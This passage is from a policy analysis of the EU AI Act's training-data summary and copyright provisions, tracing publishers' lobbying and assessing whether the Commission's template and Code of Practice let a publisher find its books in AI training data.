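The third row is a little better for publishers than it looks, because the draft annex of 28 November required the technical documentation to cover the "type and provenance of the data" and how the provider obtained it. Those records could matter in a dispute, even though the Act gives publishers no right to see them.

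The provision in the last row had a drawback for rightsholders. The European Writers' Council had asked lawmakers not to mention Article 4 of the Copyright Directive, but Article 53 cites it. Wolters Kluwer argued that this "should put an end" to the debate over whether the text and data mining exception covers AI training. The debate has since reached the Court of Justice, but the citation strengthens the case that the exception covers training.

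### How much of this was the publishers' doing?

A demand that matches the final text is weak evidence of influence, because several groups often want the same thing and lawmakers may have thought of it themselves. In *Generative AI, Copyright, and the Latest AI Act* (2023), the French law firm DDG describes the appeal of 17 November, which it attributes to 80 organisations, and infers from the match that Parliament and the Council appear to "have responded to their demands". But Parliament had adopted its clause five months before that appeal, and the presidency had proposed the broader version one month before it.

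FEP's statements of February and March 2024 are more careful, praising the Act without claiming to have shaped it. Better evidence of its influence would be a record of meetings with the negotiators, or an FEP draft whose wording appeared in the law. Neither is publicly known for the copyright clauses, so any judgement of FEP's influence has to rest mainly on the dates.

The timing gives FEP little claim to the original idea. The lead MEPs proposed disclosure of copyrighted training material on 17 April 2023. Reuters' *German authors, performers call for tougher ChatGPT rules amid copyright concerns* (2023) reports that two days later, 42 German associations and unions representing authors and performers wrote to the EU institutions asking for stronger rules. Their letter came too late to explain the proposal, though it may have encouraged MEPs to keep it. FEP issued its press release on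 14 June, when Parliament had finished its text. Publishers may have spoken to MEPs privately before April, but there is no good public evidence that they did.

The timing makes it more plausible that FEP influenced the October changes, since its June press release and the July joint statement both came before the Spanish note. But the publishers had asked for more detail about individual works, whereas the presidency widened the summary to all content and left the level of detail unchanged. FEP's joint statement with writers and booksellers came on 18 October, a day after the note. The note describes the presidency's consultations with the governments' delegations between 4 and 12 October and mentions no outside group.

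COMMUNIA has a stronger claim to have shaped the substance of the text, but a similar problem with timing. In December it was pleased that negotiators had "listened to our calls" to cover all training data, and said it had suggested in November that the law should focus on copyright policies. But in its November post, it had congratulated the Spanish presidency on having already proposed both. Its joint statement with Creative Commons, on 23 October, also came six days too late to influence that proposal. COMMUNIA's April policy paper on transparency could have reached the presidency earlier, but that is unproven, as is any private lobbying by FEP.

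COMMUNIA has a stronger claim to have influenced the recital on "main data collections", which appeared after COMMUNIA had called for a list of websites and other sources. But the negotiators did not adopt its list of opt-out protocols, and they kept the phrase "sufficiently detailed summary", which COMMUNIA had wanted to replace.

The publishers lost on two demands that hardly anyone outside the creative sector shared, the itemised list and the presumption of use. They won on opt-outs, which Bitkom and the open-knowledge groups also supported as the way to balance the two sides' interests. This suggests that the publishers succeeded mainly where groups outside the creative sector agreed with them.

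The main exception is reach beyond the EU. The July signatories had asked for duties "regardless of the jurisdiction" of training, and the same four words later appeared in recital 106. COMMUNIA had doubts about the result. This provision is the best candidate for a direct contribution by FEP and its partners, but the shared wording doesn't prove it. The phrase is common in legal writing, and the recital's stated reason, fair competition between providers, would appeal to European AI companies as much as to publishers.

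The creative sector may also have helped preserve the duties when France wanted to weaken them. French publishers and their allies lobbied their government, but Agence Europe attributes France's change of position to Germany's decision and the concessions France had won, and does not mention pressure from the cultural sector. FEP probably made a small contribution by supporting a broad campaign for disclosure, but it failed to change how much providers must disclose.

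### Disappointment in December, welcome in February

Rightsholders disagreed about the deal. On 11 December 2023, three days after it was reached, EMMA and ENPA, the European associations of magazine and newspaper publishers, called it "disappointing". In *Agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), they said that only clarity about all the sources a system used would have shown whether it had used publishers' content. They asked for a general duty of documentation "without further delay". GEMA, the German music rights society, saw the deal as "a step in the right direction" but still wanted providers to submit detailed evidence of the content they had used.

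By February, the alternative to this text was possibly a weaker one. On 1 February, the day before the ambassadors' vote, more than two hundred creative organisations urged governments to approve the Act. In IFPI's *EU AI Act Joint statement from European creators and rightsholders* (2024), they described the Act's duties as "light-touch" and "a minimum basis", and hoped these would encourage licensing. The coalition included book, newspaper and magazine publishers.

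The Federation of European Publishers welcomed the vote on 2 February, saying that the Act introduced "basic obligations" on copyright and would make general-purpose AI transparent about its training data. The federation did not repeat its demand for an itemised list.

The text might lead one to expect the opposite, since a list of main sources helps newspapers more than book publishers. Timing probably explains this better than substance does. A complaint in December might still have influenced the final drafting, while one in February could have helped the governments that wanted less disclosure.

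FEP became more demanding once Parliament had approved the Act on 13 March 2024. That day, in *Europe becomes a model for the rest of the world* (2024), it praised the rule that AI companies must respect EU copyright law even if they trained their models outside Europe. It also insisted on a place for rightsholders in the talks on implementation, so that AI companies would not be "alone to write official recommendations". The Act had left the details of the training-data information to a template from the AI Office, and FEP said this information "must really help rightsholders and fit our needs".

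## Whether the summaries let a publisher find its books

In June 2023 FEP predicted that a summary of training data would not let rightsholders protect their rights. Nobody could test this until the AI Office published its template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) does not require providers to give details of the specific works used in training, because in the Commission's view this would go beyond "just a 'summary'". FEP was therefore right that it would not get the list of works it wanted. But a publisher might still find its books indirectly, through the datasets and websites that providers have to name.

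### What providers must disclose about books

The form begins with general information. A provider chooses one of three size ranges for its text data, the middle one being 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), and describes the types of content, such as fiction, scientific writing or press articles. A publisher could learn from this that a model had trained on novels, but it would probably have suspected that already.

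The list of sources is more useful, but its level of detail depends on how the provider obtained the data. The strictest rules apply to public datasets, meaning collections that someone else compiled and anyone can download free. A provider must name and link to each "large" one. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text, that the provider used. For smaller datasets, a general description is enough.

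Under the 3% threshold, a provider could use a dataset of 200,000 novels without naming it. If the provider's public text datasets totalled 10 trillion tokens, a dataset would need more than 300 billion tokens to count as large. At roughly 130,000 tokens per novel, that is over two million novels.

Providers disclose least about licensed data. They say whether they have signed commercial licences with rightsholders or their representatives, and what type of material they cover, such as text or images. They don't have to name the licensors or the works. The Commission reasons that the rightsholders are parties to the agreements and so already know about them. That is true of a publisher that signed its own deal, but less convincing for an author whose publisher signed, or for a small publisher whose books reached the developer through a collecting society or a content aggregator.

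A provider must name other private datasets, such as those bought from data brokers, only if their use is publicly known. Otherwise it describes them in general terms, including the type of content and its language.

A provider that scraped the web itself must state on the form the names and behaviour of its crawlers, the dates of collection and the kinds of website visited. It must also list the 10% of domain names from which it took the most content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Because this ranking favours sites with a lot of text, a newspaper with a large open archive will probably be on the list, but a publisher's site with blurbs and sample chapters may not be.

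Another category, "other sources", includes material that a provider digitised itself. A developer that bought and scanned printed books would describe this in a narrative but would not have to say which books they were.

The form makes the disclosure FEP wanted optional. In the comments box for scraped data, providers "may also disclose" web addresses and "the sources of individual works". They must describe how they respected opt-outs and what they did to keep illegal content out of the training data.

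Two further rules affect older models. A company that modifies someone else's model has to summarise only the data it added and name the original model. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 may omit information that no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to recover, but they must explain why. A provider can therefore be excused for missing records, whereas FEP and its partners had wanted missing records to count against it.

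### One novel, three routes

Suppose a Portuguese publisher suspects that a chatbot's developer trained on one of its novels. What the publisher can learn from the summary depends on how the novel got into the training data.

If the novel was in a large public dataset, the publisher has a good chance of finding it. It can follow the link, download the dataset and search for the title. But the developer may have used only part of the dataset. In that case, it has to explain its general approach to selection but doesn't have to list what it kept. Finding the novel would be strong evidence that the developer copied it, but would not prove that the developer used it in training. If the dataset fell below the 3% threshold, the publisher might read only that the developer had used several smaller collections of literary text.

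If the developer's crawler took the novel from a pirate site, the site's domain should be on the list, because a site with thousands of complete books would rank high by volume. The publisher could then check whether the site offered its novel. Finding it there would help the publisher's case, since the text and data mining exception covers only lawfully accessible works. But by listing the domain, the developer would be publishing evidence against itself, and the publisher would have no way of noticing if the developer left it out. A developer that obtained the books through a file-sharing network might have no obvious domain name to list.

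If a novel was part of a private collection whose use is not publicly known, its publisher learns almost nothing from the summary, because a sentence such as "licensed and unlicensed European fiction in several languages, including works protected by copyright" would probably satisfy the form.

The Commission also recommends that providers voluntarily answer questions about domains that are not on the list. This would help a newspaper more than a book publisher, because the recommendation concerns works that rightsholders themselves "have made available on specific internet domains". It does not clearly cover a novel that someone else uploaded to a pirate site.

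A publisher without better evidence would struggle in court. In *Like Company v Google*, Szpunar advised against answering the training questions partly for lack of evidence that Google had used the claimant's articles. A list of scraped domains might give a news publisher some of that evidence, but it would help the owner of a single novel much less.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 53 also requires a copyright policy, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, describes what that policy should contain. Companies that choose to sign the Code agree to write their policy in a single document and make someone responsible for it, but the Code only encourages them to publish a summary. A publisher may therefore be unable to read the policy of a company it suspects of using its books.

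The commitments on crawling are more substantial. Signatories must not bypass paywalls and must respect opt-outs in robots.txt and other recognised machine-readable forms, according to *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*, a summary by the Network of European Museum Organisations (NEMO). The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) adds that they must exclude websites that European courts or authorities have found to be "persistently and repeatedly infringing copyright and related rights on a commercial scale". The Code also has measures to reduce the risk of infringing outputs and to deal with affected rightsholders.

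Culture Action Europe, a network of cultural organisations, objected that the commitment covers only piracy on a commercial scale, "as if the non-commercial character makes piracy acceptable". For publishers, a bigger weakness may be that a court or authority must first have found that a site infringes copyright. Pirate libraries change addresses, and a crawler could visit a new one before any such finding. The commitment is also worded for web crawlers, so it does not obviously apply to a developer that downloads a ready-made collection of books.

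The Code could still prevent some future infringement, which a list of titles alone would not do. But it gives publishers no way to check what a company has already done. Kennedys, another law firm, notes that following the Code does not guarantee compliance with EU copyright rules.

### The first summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for published summaries in January 2026 and assessed those they found. They began with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, searching the web, model pages, compliance pages and technical reports, and found no summary from any of the six. Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that they were working on understanding the requirements.

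A wider search produced four summaries, all from smaller developers, and a "data summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. Microsoft had not labelled this document as the summary the Act requires, but its structure was similar, so the researchers included it.

The researchers drew up 242 criteria from the template and scored each applicable one as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), giving more weight to the more important fields. The transparency score combined clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness score combined accessibility and comprehension. One researcher scored each document and another checked the result.

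| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The good grades show that even a small developer can fill in the form properly if it is willing. SmolLM and Apertus did especially well in the section on public datasets, where a publisher can follow a link and search. Microsoft left whole sections out of its document and answered one question about data sources by writing that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

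The study measured how well developers completed the template, not whether the template requires enough information, so the grades don't show that a publisher could find its books. Bria AI said it had trained only on licensed data, which meant it had to disclose little. Its summary got an A for usefulness, although the template does not require developers to say whose works they licensed.

Bielik's developers built it by further training a model from Mistral, and Blankvoort and colleagues found no summary for any Mistral model. A publisher could read everything SpeakLeash disclosed and still not know which books the Mistral model was trained on.

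The count was made more than six months before the AI Office could enforce the duty, so it is a poor guide to what large providers do when they face a fine. It does show that many did not treat the duty as urgent, although it had applied to new models since August 2025. The researchers noted that several major providers had released updated models since the template came out.

### Could the Act require more?

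The template reflects one reading of the AI Act. In December 2024, before the Commission had settled on the template, the French culture ministry's copyright advisers argued for a different reading, in which the Act can require a list of the content used for training.

The best argument for the publishers' reading is that the summary's stated purpose is to help copyright holders enforce their rights, and a publisher can't enforce its rights in a novel without knowing that the developer used it. Recital 107 gives listing the main data collections only as an example ("for example by listing"), so it doesn't rule out requiring providers to disclose more.

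The text better supports the narrower reading. Article 53 requires a "summary", and a record of every work would be more than that. Under the recital, providers should be able to give the summary in narrative form, which hardly suits a list of titles. Recital 108 rules out work-by-work checks by the AI Office, which would be odd if the Act required a list of works. The AI Office's template follows the narrower reading, and Article 53 requires providers to use the template. Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, but a publisher that asked it to interpret "summary" as an itemised list would probably lose.

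The Commission could have stopped short of that list and required only the names of all book datasets, whatever their size, in its template. It wrote that it required more specific details only where these were necessary for people to exercise their rights "in a meaningful manner". By that test, the 3% threshold is hard to defend for books. A publisher needs a dataset's name to search it for its titles, and a collection of 200,000 novels matters no less to their publishers when the developer has also used a vast amount of web text.

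Soon after publication, a coalition of rightsholders (authors, performers, publishers and producers) issued a joint statement against the Code, the accompanying guidelines and the template. According to Knowledgespeak, a news service for scholarly publishing, the coalition complained of a lack of ambition despite its members' "extensive and detailed engagement" in the drafting. News Media Europe, which represents news publishers, said the template "facilitates theft by AI companies".

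That accusation goes too far, since the template does not permit any copying that copyright law forbids. The complaint about ambition is fairer. The Commission defended the template by saying it had to balance rightsholders' interests against trade secrets, and it left more detail to the providers' discretion. Its vice-president Henna Virkkunen, quoted in *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* (2025) by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, called the template "another important step towards trustworthy and transparent AI" and praised it as easy to use. Ease of use matters to small developers, but it doesn't help publishers find their books in the summaries.

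### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, order corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Both limits are higher than in Parliament's 2023 text. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish their summaries, so summaries are not yet due for many of the models that prompted the publishers' campaign.

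In October 2026 a panel at the Frankfurt Book Fair discussed how well the Act was working. Dupuy (2026), in *Frankfurter Buchmesse 2026*, reports that the speakers found its tools useful but its enforcement weak. Elizabeth Crossick of RELX, which owns the scientific publisher Elsevier, called many of the requirements "very weak" and said that AI companies had little incentive to comply without consequences. The Act does provide for fines, so the article's summary that the rules "lack penalties" is wrong. Crossick's point about incentives is still reasonable, because a fine deters companies only if they expect the AI Office to impose it. Even strict enforcement would produce complete summaries rather than lists of titles.

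Crossick wanted stricter rules in advance and liability provisions, because lawsuits come after the content has been taken. Todd Carpenter, who heads the US standards body NISO, preferred flexible rules. He expected business customers to push AI developers towards systems that can cite their sources. That may help scholarly publishers, whose readers need citations, but a company buying a chatbot for customer service seems to have less reason to care which novels it was trained on.

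### The presumption of use returns

Publishers could also try to shift the burden of proof. Parliament's resolution of March 2026 took up the presumption of use for companies that are not transparent about their training data. The committee report that preceded it, the European Parliament's *Bericht über das Urheberrecht und generative künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), names Axel Voss as rapporteur. Voss is the MEP who had argued for an opt-in rule in 2023. IO+'s *Media vs Big Tech* reports that the resolution rejects a single buyout sum and calls for immediate and proportionate compensation, with publishers free to set their own rates through voluntary licences. The resolution is not binding, and the Commission would have to propose a law. In France, a bill to create a presumption of use has stalled.

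The technology industry opposes a rebuttable presumption of use. In a July policy paper, Bitkom (2026) called for "proportionate transparency, not new presumptions" and warned against reopening the EU framework through new national rules. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief financed by Meta, Biga (2026) lists such a presumption as a major barrier to data for AI, along with any requirement that developers license every piece of content. Biga argues that every rule on training data trades creators' gains against those of the AI sector, and that copyright would still protect creators against infringing outputs.

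Protection against outputs has some value, but it would not help the publisher of a novel that a model was trained on and never reproduced. The concern about barriers is more serious. If a publisher could trigger the presumption simply by naming a book, a developer might have to answer thousands of unfounded claims. Requiring some initial evidence, such as a chatbot's detailed and accurate answers about an obscure novel, would reduce that risk. A developer with good records could then rebut the claim by showing the court that the book was not in its training data, without making that data public.

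The presumption's value to publishers would depend largely on what counts as transparency. If a developer could avoid the presumption by filling in the Commission's template, it could describe an unnamed private collection in one sentence, and the publisher of a novel in that collection would be no better off. To help that publisher, the presumption would have to apply unless the developer disclosed individual works, at least to their rightsholders. This would bring back the demand for an itemised list in another form.

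Publishers renewed that demand at the 2026 Frankfurt Book Fair. The *Frankfurter Appell*, from the German book trade association Börsenverein, calls for transparency about data and effective ways to enforce rights. Börsenblatt's *Auftakt der Frankfurter Buchmesse* (2026) reported that more than 100 publishers supported it on 6 October, the opening day. Three days later the number had passed 150, according to The Village Україна's *Понад 150 видавців вимагають від ЄС зобов'язати розробників ШІ розкривати дані* (2026). The signatories want the EU to oblige AI companies to disclose the works they trained on. They say that companies could do this but choose not to, and often ignore express opt-outs. They add that most publishers cannot afford to gather evidence and fight long lawsuits against the largest international corporations.

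Crossick told the Frankfurt panel that the appeal asks policymakers to make existing rules effective before adding new ones. That is hard to reconcile with the request for titles, because on the Commission's reading the existing rules do not entitle publishers to the titles, however well the AI Office enforces those rules. To get them, publishers would need a broader template, a court ruling in favour of the French advisers' reading, or new legislation. The EU's review of its copyright rules was still under way in October.
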